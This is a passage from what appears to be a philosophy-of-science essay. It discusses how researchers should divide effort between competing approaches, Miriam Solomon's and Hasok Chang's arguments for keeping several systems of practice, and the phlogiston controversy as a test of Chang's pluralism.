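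The same people might instead be working on two complete solutions to one problem, either of which would be enough. Each solution is as hard as one of the parts, and the chances of finding the two solutions are independent.

| People on each | Chance of success if the field needs both | Chance of success if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
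| 100 and 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

When either solution is enough, how people are split between them makes no difference, because each person reduces the chance that everyone fails by the same proportion wherever they work. When the field needs both, the split matters more than anything else. The people and the difficulty of the work are the same in both cases, so nobody could find the right split by studying how well each group is doing. A bandit model would also hide the difference, because it scores each option separately. Someone who tried each part alone when both were needed would record no successes and conclude that both were worthless.

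Scientists often do not know which column describes their problem. Suppose they are sure they need part 1 and think there is an even chance that it is enough by itself. They do best with about 67 people on part 1 and 33 on part 2, which gives them a 55% chance of success, compared with 43% if everyone works on part 1. They should put everyone on part 1 only if the chance that they need part 2 is below about 14%.

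This kind of diversity ends when the field has solved one part of the problem and everyone can move to what remains, not when one approach defeats the other. If both parts need continuing work, it doesn't end. When everyone agrees what the parts are, it is fair to call this a division of labour rather than a plurality of approaches. That description is less fair when each group thinks its own part is the whole problem, since the groups will then argue like rivals although the field needs them both.

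### Solomon's rule

Success rates also don't show which cases a method succeeds in, and this can affect whether the method is worth keeping. Suppose that methods 1 and 2 have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, so that they cure 60 and 50 of every 100 patients. If the 50 are all among the 60, doctors lose nothing by dropping method 2. But if 20 of them are patients whom method 1 does not help, doctors could cure 80 by giving method 2 to everyone for whom method 1 has failed. If they could tell beforehand which method suits which patients, they could assign the methods accordingly, which is the kind of arrangement that Chang calls division of domain.

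The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that dissent is proper while each rival theory has some empirical success that the others lack, and that consensus is proper only when one theory has all the successes. In *Consensus in Science*, a paper from the same year, she argues from history that science has often progressed without consensus, so agreement has no special connection with rationality, progress or truth. She thinks philosophers need a theory of good dissent instead. Zollman's model cannot support her defense of lasting dissent, because he counts a group that is still divided at the end of his simulation as a failure.

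Solomon's rule also covers how many scientists should hold each view. The number should be proportional to the view's relative empirical success, according to PSA's *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* (2022), a note for a meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. If two theories had successes in the ratio of 60 to 50, about 55 scientists in 100 would hold one and 45 the other. The prize-seeking chemists in one version of Kitcher's model divide in a similar way, in proportion to the prospects of the methods. How good such a split is depends on the payoffs. With the square-root returns above, a division of 55 and 45 produces 7.80, almost the best possible. But if the field needs two equally hard parts done, it should divide evenly, whatever each group has achieved so far.

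Rewarding past success also puts new theories at the disadvantage that worried Kuhn. Solomon's rule is about the views scientists hold, while the arguments from diminishing returns and changing rates support only diversity of effort.

Solomon's condition for consensus may also be too strict. According to *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), arguably no scientific theory has ever met it, not even plate tectonics, which she treats as the ideal case. If so, geologists following it would have to stay divided over whether continents move as long as some rival theory explained something that plate tectonics did not. The paper also criticises her for praising dissent without considering how people have used it as a political tool against scientific evidence.

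Kitcher defends some of the same dissenters on weaker grounds. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was large enough to move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off than if they had given up, even if every geologist should have agreed that the theory was inferior. In his view, the dissenters were useful because the majority might have been wrong. That reason weakens as evidence accumulates for one side, whereas Solomon's reason remains until the losing side has no success of its own.

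Solomon could relax her condition by ignoring minor successes, but scientists would then have to agree on which successes are minor. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), however, according to PSA, she recognises the importance of consensus in medicine, and of the conferences where doctors try to reach it. Doctors have to treat patients before research is complete, so agreement has a value for them that it may not have for geologists.

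### Disagreement about what counts as success

All these calculations assume that everyone counts the same things as successes. But in Kitcher's general statement of the problem, each scientist may have a different goal for the field and a different way of ranking theories, so the best division of labour may differ between them. He considers a field badly organised if another division would serve every scientist's goal better. He then assumes a single goal and a single ranking for the rest of the paper, and says that dropping this assumption only makes the problem more complicated.

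Suppose half of the field values the two methods' output at 0.6√*a* and 0.5√*b*, as before, and the other half at 0.5√*a* and 0.6√*b*. The first half wants 59 people on method 1 and 41 on method 2, and the second half wants the reverse. Any move between these two splits helps one half and harms the other, so Kitcher's test does not favor either one. More evidence about the methods would not settle the disagreement, since everyone already knows exactly what each method produces. A modeller could average the two valuations, but would first have to decide how much weight to give each, which is what the two halves disagree about.

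The disagreement also limits what scientists can learn from each other. In Zollman's model, a scientist adds her colleagues' successes to her own when she estimates how well a method works. If she counts a study as a success when it leads to a cure, and her colleague does so when it explains why patients fell ill, she cannot add his 600 successes in 1,000 trials to hers. They could read all of each other's results for 10,000 rounds and still prefer different methods, without either making a mistake about the evidence.

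## Chang's case for keeping several systems of practice

Chang thinks it is normal for scientists in the same field to have different aims, and he builds this into the unit he uses to describe science, the system of practice. *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (Chang, 2016) defines it as "a coherent set of epistemic activities performed with a view to achieve certain aims". Epistemic activities produce or test knowledge, such as measuring, classifying and explaining. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) gives the definition as a "coherent set of epistemic principles", which makes a system of practice sound like a theory. At least one of two contradictory theories must be wrong, but two groups of scientists who do different things for different purposes can both succeed, and Chang's argument relies on this.

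### Five systems of atomic chemistry

Chang's lecture illustrates the idea with nineteenth-century chemistry. John Dalton, who introduced the atomic theory into chemistry, thought a water molecule had one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. Europe's best chemists took fifty years to agree that it had two hydrogen atoms. Chang finds at least five systems of practice in the atomic chemistry of that century.

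| System | What its chemists mostly did | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | Measured the weights in which substances combine | The composition of each substance |
| Electrochemical | Split substances with a battery and noted which electrode each element went to | An explanation of reactions by electrical attraction |
| Volume and weight | Measured the volumes of gases as well as weights | The number of atoms in each molecule |
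| Substitution | Replaced one part of a compound with another | A classification of organic compounds |
| Geometric | Worked out how atoms are arranged, often with ideas from the study of crystals | The real shape of molecules |

These chemists did separate jobs, but they also disagreed about some of the same questions. Amedeo Avogadro, who founded the volume-and-weight system, assumed that equal volumes of all gases contain equal numbers of molecules. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, so each oxygen molecule has to supply two water molecules, and Avogadro concluded that each oxygen molecule contains two atoms. This made no sense to the electrochemists, who thought that two oxygen atoms would carry the same kind of charge and repel each other.

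By the 1860s, chemists had used valency (roughly, the number of bonds an atom can form) to combine the last three systems and had agreed on H₂O. Zollman could describe this as a long period of transient diversity that ended well. Chang says that even people who hope for a unified theory should see the benefit of developing several systems until someone can unify them. But he also sees a loss, because the new structural chemists stopped trying to explain how and why bonds form and break. Chemists still differed over what chemistry should explain, and many electrochemists went on working with electrical attraction, discovered ions and helped create the new field of physical chemistry.

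### Active, normative and epistemic

In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), Chang calls his position "active normative epistemic pluralism". He uses "pluralism" to mean a commitment to maintain several systems of practice in every field.

Chang's position is active because he wants people to create alternatives, or revive old ones, in fields that have only one system. He doesn't expect busy specialists to do all this. Historians and philosophers can recover lost knowledge and extend it, which he calls complementary science. For example, he followed instructions from 1806 for growing a tree of silver. Zinc wire on a glass plate coated with silver nitrate solution soon sprouts silver branches, and Chang got the same result with copper wire and plastic. Chemists have long known that silver will coat copper, but he says many are surprised to see the silver keep growing. Gordin (2014), in *The Tory Interpretation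 of History*, a review of the 2012 book, says Chang is the only practitioner of complementary science he knows of. Reviving an experiment is also much less than reviving a system of practice, which needs a group of people pursuing an aim.

Chang's position is normative. He believes that a field with only one system of practice is probably unhealthy and that we should consider reforming it. Zollman would first ask whether the field had tested the alternatives before reaching consensus.

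Chang's pluralism is epistemic because it concerns how people gain knowledge and makes no claim about what the world is ultimately like. According to Veigl (2016), in *Scientific Pluralism – A Call for Action?*, Chang would remain a pluralist even if the world turned out to have a single underlying order. He illustrates this with a joke in which a teacher asks a boy whether he copied his essay about his dog from his brother, since the two essays are identical, and the boy says no, it's the same dog. In the same way, a single reality doesn't require a single theory. The analogy has a limit, though, because two accurate essays about the same dog can't disagree about how many legs it has.

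Chang's best-known slogan is "many things go", in contrast to Feyerabend's "anything goes". Chang asks scientists to judge the systems in their field as they normally would, but to award a second prize, and perhaps a third, along with the first, while still giving some systems nothing.

### Three reasons to doubt that one system is enough

Kusch identifies three general motivations for this position. The broadest is that the world is inexhaustibly complex, so people can't expect to capture it in one system and should use all the good ones they have. Chang likes the chemist Joseph Priestley's comparison of knowledge to a circle of light, whose boundary with the darkness grows as the circle does.

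This argument works only if a second system in the same field would reveal something the first one misses. Otherwise, scientists could cope with a complex world by dividing it into more and more specialised fields with one system each. The argument is also in tension with Chang's claim that he is saying nothing about what the world is like. He could instead argue that people's systems always leave something out because people have limited minds and aims. That claim is easier to defend and would serve him as well. Chang also thinks that a mature science gives up the hope of possessing the whole truth. Veigl finds this circular, because Chang describes a mature science as a pluralist one.

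Chang also compares science with a liberal democracy. In Kusch's summary, pluralism is central to liberal democracy, liberal democracy is the best form of political organisation, and science is a political community of a sort, so pluralism should be central to science. The step from citizens to theories is weak. Democracies tolerate minority opinions partly because citizens have rights and have to live together, whether or not their opinions are true, and theories have no rights. Democracies also don't act on every opinion at once, since a parliament with six parties still passes one budget.

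The comparison works better as a warning about power. Chang worries that science relies on the good will and good judgement of peer reviewers and could turn into an oligarchy or mob rule. That is a reason to make it easy for outsiders to publish and win grants, but not to keep a system of practice that has already had a fair hearing.

Chang's remaining motivation is the failure of reductionism, the search for one basic level of explanation. He says that the sequence of ever more basic units has no end and that wholes are sometimes simpler than their parts. For example, the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas follow a simple law, although nobody could track all its molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, that the physical descriptions of economic events may have nothing in common. For instance, people can pay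 with coins, cheques or electronic transfers, and no physical law picks out everything that counts as a payment.

Nobody knows whether physics has a bottom level, but the argument holds even if it does, because an economist could not use a final theory of physics. However, the argument shows only that different levels need different theories. A monist can accept one best theory for physics and another for economics and still reject Chang's claim that each field should have several.

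### What people gain when systems coexist

Chang bases most of his case on seven benefits, four from letting systems coexist and three from their interaction. Only some of these benefits would disappear if scientists learned which system was best at a given aim.

Hedging is the benefit closest to Zollman's argument. Scientists can't predict how their field will develop, so Chang thinks they should keep several lines of inquiry open even if they are looking for one ultimate truth. He cites Larry Laudan, who argued that past scientists were often confident in theories that their successors rejected, and Kyle Stanford, who argued that scientists tend not to think of the theories that will later replace their own. Chang wants scientists to watch every theory whose probability is not negligible, in case new evidence makes it more likely.

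By this wording, hedging against a theory's success ends when its probability becomes negligible. Laudan's argument is a reason to be cautious in judging when that has happened. Stanford's argument helps Chang less, because preserving existing theories doesn't protect a field against one nobody has thought of. In optics, for example, the particle and wave theories of light competed for a long time, and each produced a great deal of knowledge, as Chang pointed out in 2024, but quantum mechanics replaced both. Even a perfect division of effort between the two would not have included quantum mechanics, although work on both may have helped physicists find it.

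The next benefit is that different systems can cover different domains. Physicists use classical mechanics for some problems and quantum mechanics for others, and Chang would keep both even if they contradict each other in some deep sense. Even a theory that could in principle cover everything might answer some questions more slowly than one that needs less calculation. Knowing which theory is more accurate doesn't remove this benefit, because an engineer who is sure that quantum mechanics is more accurate may still have no use for it when designing a bridge.

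Monists can reply that classical mechanics is a convenient approximation to quantum mechanics rather than a second theory, because quantum mechanics explains why classical mechanics works for large objects. On either view, people should keep using classical mechanics, though not as a rival to quantum mechanics.

The argument from different aims is harder to answer. Chang sees no convincing reason to think that science has one overriding aim, and he doubts that any one system will satisfy every human need. A chemist who wanted to classify organic compounds had no reason to adopt the electrochemical system just because it was better at explaining reactions. This benefit of keeping several systems would disappear if one system became the best at everything, but evidence that a system is best at one thing doesn't reduce it.

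A monist might say that groups with different aims belong in different fields. After physical chemistry became a separate field, each kind of chemist could in principle have had a single system. Whether that counts as two systems in one field or one system in each of two may be partly a matter of labels. It matters more whether anyone still funds work on an aim the majority has given up.

Chang also values having several ways to satisfy the same aim, which he calls multiple satisfaction. For example, he wants to keep the Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac, Feynman and Bohm formulations of quantum mechanics, because each gives a different insight and adds to the joy of understanding, even where their predictions are the same. The French physicist Pierre Duhem claimed that English physicists had weak minds and could understand things only through mechanical models. Chang replies that if they do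 think this way, they are entitled to their models.

This benefit doesn't depend on doubt about which formulation is right, so it can last after the evidence has been gathered. Veigl expects that it won't appeal to anyone who finds a single theory more beautiful. It is also a modest reason for maintaining several systems of practice, because a physicist can learn five formulations from textbooks without a separate research community for each.

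### What systems gain from each other

When no single system achieves an aim well enough, people can combine several. Chang's favourite example of such integration is the Global Positioning System. Engineers use Newtonian physics to keep the satellites in place, quantum mechanics to make their atomic clocks, and special and general relativity to correct those clocks. The system then maps the round earth on a grid that treats it as stationary, and gives people on the ground directions as if the earth were flat.

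Some of these theories do contradict each other, because time is the same for every observer in Newton's physics but not in relativity, yet engineers use both in the same device. General relativity also describes the satellites' orbits, but engineers use Newton's theory there because it is easier. And a flat street map doesn't contradict the fact that the earth is round. Satellite navigation therefore needs several bodies of knowledge, but it doesn't need communities that disagree about which of them is right.

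Integration can also end a plurality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes astrophysicists who model the puzzling features of a radio source separately and then join the models into one. Navigation engineers combine Newtonian physics and quantum mechanics without making either redundant, because people need both for many other things. If one system is known to be enough for an aim, there is nothing to integrate for that aim.

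Another benefit is co-optation, which means borrowing from a system without adopting it. Lavoisier, for instance, built his oxygen chemistry partly on experiments by Priestley and Henry Cavendish, who explained burning by phlogiston. Chang expects such borrowing because each system develops under constraints that may stop its members from producing something that would help them. A system that is worse at a given aim may still produce useful results, so this benefit can remain even after scientists decide which system is best.

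But scientists can borrow existing results without keeping the system that produced them. Co-optation is a reason to maintain a system only while people expect something new from it, and even then the system has to compete with others for funding. Veigl adds that a scientist who borrows from an unpopular system may damage her reputation, and thinks Chang should say more about policies that would encourage such borrowing.

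The last benefit Chang describes is competition. He complains that philosophers treat it as keeping score, when it also makes scientists less complacent about their assumptions and exposes weak arguments. Another system's success may also draw their attention to an aim they had neglected. Feyerabend gave the example of the tension between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, which led to special relativity.

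Chang found that early electrochemistry benefited from disagreement. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle used a battery to split water, and saw hydrogen appear at one wire and oxygen at another almost two inches away. Later experimenters increased the distance to three feet. If the current breaks up individual particles of water, it is hard to explain why the two gases emerge so far apart. Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water was an element, which combined with positive electricity to make oxygen and with negative electricity to make hydrogen. Theodor von Grotthuss proposed a chain of water molecules between the wires, in which each oxygen atom that lost its hydrogen took some from the next molecule. Rudolf Clausius thought that water must contain hydrogen and oxygen atoms in every possible combination, as well as single atoms.

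Chemists settled the question only around 1900, when they accepted that substances in solution split into free ions. Until then, they argued about theory while their experimental methods became fairly standard, and the field flourished. Chang thinks they were entirely rational not to settle on one theory. Zollman could agree, since the question was open and the dispute eventually ended. The case is good evidence that transient diversity may need to last a century, but it gives no reason to have kept Ritter's theory after 1900.

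Chang has two further arguments for keeping a defeated system. He says that a winner shouldn't become a monopolist, so the field should stay easy to enter. He also thinks that a failing system is worth keeping as a reminder of valuable aims that nobody has achieved. The second argument is weak, because a historian or a good review article could remind scientists of those aims for much less than a research group costs. The argument for easy entry is more persuasive, but it protects newcomers rather than any particular defeated system. Feyerabend's argument about tests is a better reason to keep a defeated system, provided that the system still suggests experiments nobody has done.

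### Which things go

Chang rejects critics' suspicion that a philosopher who lets several conflicting systems flourish has become a relativist. Relativists, he argues, either decline to judge or treat the available alternatives as equal, whereas pluralists judge them and commit themselves. A relativist also has no reason to create an alternative where none exists. Judging is difficult, but he points out that monists face a harder version of the problem because they have to pick just one system.

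This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that pluralists can't judge at all, but it leaves open what standard they should use. Ross (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis that neither Chang nor Longino firmly separates their view from relativism. Chang defines a system of practice by its coherent activities and aims, which astrologers also have, and he holds that a system succeeds to the extent that it achieves its own epistemic values. An astrologer who tries to predict elections will fail by her own standard, but one who tries to help her clients make sense of their lives may succeed. Chang could say that the second astrologer's aim has nothing to do with knowledge, but she may disagree, and he would then need a standard from outside both their systems.

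Critics have argued this point using astrology and Scientology as examples. According to one reconstruction of Chang's argument, he assumes that his pluralism would exclude astrology but doesn't show it. Appealing to shared values such as predictive power may not help, because the two sides can interpret them differently. Gordin, who admires the book, also finds its treatment of fringe theories surprisingly casual.

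Chang partly answers this in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). He rejects the idea that theories are true when they correspond to an ultimate reality, and holds that a statement is true to the extent that people can rely on it in activities that fit together in practice, a quality he calls operational coherence. Conflicting systems may then each contain truths, but reality still limits what people can say, because activities can fail whatever anyone believes. This deals with the astrologer who predicts elections, but the test is weak for practices whose aims are easy to satisfy, because whether an activity works depends partly on what people want from it.

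It is just as unclear when a field should drop a system. Chang wants "as many of the best systems as we can afford", which suggests dropping the worst system when money runs short. But scientists can rank systems only if they have a common scale, and he doubts that systems with different aims share one. He also wants to keep failing systems, which are presumably not among the best.

Chang's replies about cost, as Veigl reports them, mostly defend having a second system and don't settle whether to fund a fourth or a tenth. Exploratory research is often cheap and may need only a few salaries. Putting everyone on one approach can also be wasteful. Chang's example is physicists' heavy commitment to string theory, which he thinks has produced fewer insights than they hoped. He also suggests that more debate would attract more people to science, and argues that reviving a discarded theory costs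 much more than keeping it alive. But his own silver tree, which he revived after two centuries with a wire and a plastic envelope, suggests that revival is sometimes cheap.

In his 2024 paper on Feyerabend and Kuhn, Chang leaves the division of resources to the methods that democracies use, imperfectly but reasonably, when interests compete. What he calls tolerant pluralism asks little of individual scientists. The members of each system can be monists, even dogmatic ones, as long as they don't suppress the other systems. They need protection and autonomy, but they don't need to dominate the field. Interactive pluralism, which he considers the higher form, also requires them to regard other systems as worth engaging with, though they may still believe their own is superior.

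Ross's historical evidence suggests that even toleration may be hard to achieve. Between about 1920 and 1950, Sewall Wright, R. A. Fisher and Theodosius Dobzhansky took different approaches to evolution, and Ross finds friction and conflict in their work. Friction is compatible with Chang's view, since he counts competition as a benefit, but friction makes it risky to let the members of one system decide whether another should survive. Somebody still has to judge whether scientists gave up a system for good reasons. Chang does so himself in the opening case study of *Is Water H₂O?*, concluding that chemists were wrong to abandon phlogiston.

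## The phlogiston dispute as a test of Chang's view

Chang writes that he became a pluralist because he could not honestly convince himself that the phlogiston theory was simply wrong. By about 1800 most chemists had given up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, for Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Historians have usually treated this change, the Chemical Revolution, as a model of how a science replaces one theory with another. If chemists should have kept phlogiston, even a consensus that looks well founded may have come too early.

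### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl took the name phlogiston from the Greek word for combustible. Chemists who followed him thought wood burns because it contains phlogiston, and gives off heat and light as the phlogiston escapes. They thought phlogiston also escaped, more slowly, when a metal rusted or crumbled into an earthy powder when heated. They called this powder a calx, and chemists now call it an oxide.

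If a metal becomes a calx by losing phlogiston, adding phlogiston should turn the calx back into metal. Charcoal burns well, so it should be rich in phlogiston, and heating a calx with charcoal does produce metal. Smelters had been doing this for centuries. The theory also explained why metals are all shiny and easy to shape, since they are rich in phlogiston. Something burning in a closed jar often goes out before it has burned up. Joseph Priestley, the English chemist who did most to develop the theory in the 1770s, thought this happened because the air had absorbed all the phlogiston it could hold.

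Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why a metal gets heavier when it becomes a calx, since the metal was supposed to be losing phlogiston. Lavoisier took up this problem in 1772. He burned phosphorus and sulphur in a glass turned upside down over water, and found that they gained weight while the air in the glass shrank. According to Kusch, he wrote down three successive hypotheses in sealed notes: that phosphorus absorbs air as it burns, that it also releases phlogiston, and that phlogiston is unnecessary. The second hypothesis was reasonable, and phlogiston chemists later defended versions of it. Priestley, for instance, came to think that a metal takes up water as it loses phlogiston.

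In August 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that was four or five times better than ordinary air by his test of air quality. He thought it was air with very little phlogiston, so it could absorb more than usual from a burning object, and he called it dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier repeated the experiment and concluded that the gas was the part of the air the metal had absorbed when it became a calx. He later named it oxygen.

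### Two accounts of water

In 1766 another English chemist, Henry Cavendish, had produced the gas now called hydrogen by dropping metals into acid. He and Priestley thought for a time that this "inflammable air" was phlogiston itself. In 1783 Priestley tested the idea by heating lead calx in it with a burning lens. The calx turned into lead and the gas disappeared, as he had predicted.

But Cavendish had also exploded inflammable air with Priestley's dephlogisticated air and obtained water. Lavoisier therefore proposed that water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, not an element. On this view, Priestley's lead calx had given up its oxygen, which had joined the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had not noticed any water because he had collected the gas over water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found water.

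Cavendish had worked out a new version of phlogiston theory in which water was an element. Hydrogen was water with too much phlogiston, oxygen was water with too little, and when they combined, the excess and the shortage cancelled out, leaving water. A calx was a metal that had lost phlogiston and gained water. If *w* stands for water and *φ* for phlogiston, oxygen is *w* − *φ*. Lavoisier described a calx as metal + oxygen, and Cavendish could describe it as metal + *w* − *φ*, which is the same sum. Cavendish saw this in 1784. He remarked that it would be very difficult to find out by experiment which opinion was true, and he stayed with phlogiston.

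In a public demonstration in 1785, Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings, and inflammable air (hydrogen) came out at the other end. The weight gained by the barrel plus the weight of the gas equalled the weight of the steam used up. He also made water from hydrogen and oxygen, and reported that a pound of it needed 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The true ratio is about eight to one, so his figure for hydrogen was about 18% too high, and the phlogiston chemists who doubted his precision were right. They could also accept the weights from the gun barrel experiment, because if phlogiston weighs nothing, a follower of Cavendish could say that the iron had absorbed water and given its phlogiston to the rest of the steam.

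The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan held a version of the phlogiston theory that was easier to refute. He thought inflammable air was phlogiston and that it combined with oxygen to form "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide. Since Cavendish had obtained water instead, Kirwan suggested that the two gases made water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. He defended this in a 1787 book. Within a year, Marie-Anne Lavoisier had translated it into French, and her husband Antoine and his allies had answered it chapter by chapter. Experiments also showed that a calx gave off fixed air only if it contained carbon impurities. Kirwan gave up in 1791, saying that he knew of no clear and decisive experiment in which phlogiston and oxygen formed fixed air.

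### Why Chang thinks chemists gave up too soon

Chang (2012) concludes in *Water* that "phlogiston was killed prematurely". His argument starts from philosophers' failure to explain why chemists had to drop phlogiston. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang 2010) examines the best attempts at an explanation.

Kitcher argued that by the mid-1780s Lavoisier's theory dealt with far more of the experimental results than any version of the phlogiston theory. Chang objects that Kitcher examines Kirwan's errors closely but not Cavendish's mature theory, and passes quickly over Lavoisier's errors. Lavoisier thought all acids contained oxygen, but hydrochloric acid does not. He also thought the heat of a fire came from caloric, a weightless fluid that oxygen gas releases when it becomes part of a solid or liquid. Yet gunpowder burns without air, using oxygen that is already in solid form, and burning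 carbon gives out heat even though it produces a gas.

Andrew Pyle argued that Lavoisier's theory was simpler because it explained burning with three factors, while the compromise theories needed four. Chang replies that Lavoisier also believed in a substance of light, which brings his total to four, and that a difference of one substance is a poor reason for choosing a theory of chemistry. The historian Ursula Klein (2014) supports him on the count. In *A Revolution that never happened*, she finds 27 hypothetical simple substances in Lavoisier's system and only two, phlogiston and the matter of heat, in the phlogiston systems.

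Alan Musgrave argued that phlogiston chemists stopped making successful new predictions after 1783. Chang answers that Lavoisier had none either. Lavoisier had expected hydrogen and oxygen to form an acid, and he proposed that water was a compound only after Cavendish had obtained water. His prediction that iron filings would rust in water and give off hydrogen followed equally well from Cavendish's theory.

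These replies show that a well-informed chemist could reasonably have kept phlogiston in 1784, but they treat Lavoisier's system as something to accept or reject whole. Chemists later dropped his theories of acids and of caloric but still regarded oxygen as an element and water as a compound. His errors were serious, but they were easier to repair than those of the phlogiston theory, which nobody could have corrected by dropping phlogiston.

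Chang also argues that the consensus formed more slowly and was less complete than historians say. His book lists 26 men of science who did not go along with Lavoisier. Fourteen were die-hards, including Priestley, the engineer James Watt and the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Seven were fence-sitters, such as Cavendish. The other five were younger critics with new objections, including Humphry Davy, who showed that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel not to use the word "caloric", because Banks and his friends thought the French system was about to collapse.

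Chang thinks chemistry lost several things when it abandoned phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers stopped asking why metals resemble each other, and chemists had no good answer until the theory of electrons. Phlogiston also resembled what scientists now call chemical potential energy, which a chemistry based on weights ignored. Chang suggests that chemists who kept phlogiston would have made faster progress in the study of energy and electricity, and might have discovered the photoelectric effect, cathode rays and radioactivity sooner.

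### Chang's picture of Lavoisier

Kusch first objects that Chang has adopted the losers' picture of the dispute. Chang describes Priestley and his allies as mature, brilliant and pluralist amateurs who worked with cheap equipment, and Lavoisier as a dogmatist who ran a ruthless campaign with expensive instruments. Kusch points out that Lavoisier paid for most of his instruments himself, that Cavendish and Kirwan were also very rich, and that Priestley had a wealthy patron and a commercial interest in selling instruments. Lavoisier's closest allies disagreed with him in public, even in joint publications.

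Kusch is right about this, but the chemists' characters have little to do with how good their theories were. The complaint matters mainly if Chang needs the campaign to explain why so many people converted, and in 2010 he said the campaign was not enough to explain it. He argued that if Lavoisier's theory had won only because Lavoisier promoted it well, phlogiston would have returned after the revolutionary government executed him in 1794, and it never did in any strength. Chang explains the outcome mainly by a long-term trend towards thinking of substances as combinations of stable building blocks that chemists could track by weight. Phlogiston fitted this idea badly, because chemists had thought of it as a principle that gave other substances their properties.

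One of Kusch's points about Priestley does bear on the evidence. Chang regards the phlogiston chemists as the better experimenters, but Kusch quotes the historian Frederic Holmes on Priestley's trouble with weighing. According to Holmes, Priestley had come to agree by the mid-1770s that weights should decide questions about composition, but he had little practice at weighing and never obtained stable results. So although Priestley was brilliant at discovering gases, he may have been the weaker judge of what they were made of.

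### Whether there was a phlogiston system to keep

Chang asks scientists to maintain systems of practice, but Kusch doubts that phlogiston chemistry was a single system. Stahl, the French chemists and the British chemists had different methods and aims. Even within Britain and Ireland, Cavendish rejected the claim about fixed air on which Kirwan built his theory, and Lavoisier used Cavendish's objection against Kirwan. Chang defines a system of practice as a coherent set of activities, so he can't treat activities that don't form such a set as versions of the same system.

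Lavoisier had made a similar complaint, comparing phlogiston to Proteus, the god who kept changing shape. Chang answers that Christians have no reason to become Scientologists because Scientologists agree with each other and Christians don't. This is a good defense of each phlogiston chemist, who could hold a consistent theory whatever his colleagues thought, but it does not tell a funder which theory to keep funding. The obvious candidate is Cavendish's, but Chang and his critics disagree about the chemistry. Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, report that each of the main late phlogiston theories either reached an impasse over internal problems or had features that other phlogiston chemists could not accept. Chang finds no contradictions in Cavendish's theory. Both claims could be true, since a consistent theory may still have no followers.

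Klein goes further and doubts that the two sides were doing different kinds of chemistry. Both explained reactions as the separation and recombination of stable ingredients, and both used quantitative methods. Phlogiston chemists regarded metals, sulphur and phosphorus as compounds and their calxes and acids as relatively simple. Lavoisier reversed this classification, so chemists could move easily from one system to the other. Jacoby, in *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, agrees that the two sides shared a practice. He argues that both also trusted the balance, and that this gave them good reasons, independent of social factors, to prefer oxygen.

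If Klein and Jacoby are right, the two theories were rivals in one field, and the dispute is the kind in which Zollman expects diversity to end. Chang answered Kusch and Klein in *The Chemical Revolution revisited* (2015). He accepted that Lavoisier had not drastically changed chemists' ideas about what substances exist, but maintained that the two sides had different standards for judging a theory. In his book he says that Lavoisier's side valued simplicity, while Priestley's side valued completeness and wanted to account for every odd result. The two sides also cared about different problems, such as the chemistry of salts on one side and the weather on the other.

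Klein seems right about the chemistry of gases and metals, where the two sides argued most. Their aims there don't seem to have differed the way those of a chemist who wants to classify compounds differ from those of one who wants to explain electrical attraction. But Jacoby's argument from the balance works better against Kirwan than against Cavendish, whose sums matched Lavoisier's.

### How many chemists held out

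A list of 26 names means little unless we know how many chemists converted. Kusch cites the historian Carleton Perrin's count for France, in which 45 authors had accepted the central claims of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 declared their support during the 1790s. Only six, or 8% of the total, kept resisting after 1789.

The list also has problems. Three of the men on it had died by 1786, so they aren't evidence that resistance continued after 1789. Claude-Louis Berthollet, whom Chang counts as a fence-sitter because he doubted Lavoisier's theory of acids, published attacks on phlogiston and helped write the reply to Kirwan. Johan Gadolin, another fence-sitter, published the first textbook of Lavoisier's chemistry in Swedish in 1798. Davy considered reviving phlogiston while Britain was at war with France, and dropped the project when the war ended. Kusch thinks Cavendish is the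 only important fence-sitter left.

In his reply, Chang maintained that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete. Events outside France give this claim some support. The debate reached Germany and Sweden five to ten years later, and Martin Klaproth, the most famous German chemist of the time, told the Prussian Academy in 1792 that he could not choose between the systems until he had the instruments to repeat the synthesis of water. As far as Klein knows, Klaproth never repeated it, but he was teaching Lavoisier's system by 1807.

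Even if Lavoisier's victory was slow, that does little to support phlogiston. Chang says that most of the younger critics were not phlogiston chemists, and an objection to caloric is no reason to believe in phlogiston. The list does show that chemists had more than two options and often accepted only parts of Lavoisier's system. For some years France also kept a dissenting minority of close to a tenth, which by the earlier arithmetic would be enough to notice an improvement in a neglected method. But Perrin counted what people declared in print, which doesn't show how much work they did on phlogiston.

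### Reasons to trust Lavoisier

Kusch considers his argument about trust the most important. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the experiments and theories of the time did not compel anyone to give up phlogiston. But he says most chemists still had overwhelmingly good reasons to do so, because scientists learn most of what they know from other people. They judge whom to believe by track record, professional standing and the opinions of colleagues, and by the 1790s these favoured Lavoisier's side.

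Trust matters most when scientists can't agree on which experiments were done properly. Priestley said that a careful chemist who turned a calx back into metal would always find a little fixed air. Lavoisier said that anyone who found it had used contaminated materials. Each judged the experiment by whether it gave the result he expected, which the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress.

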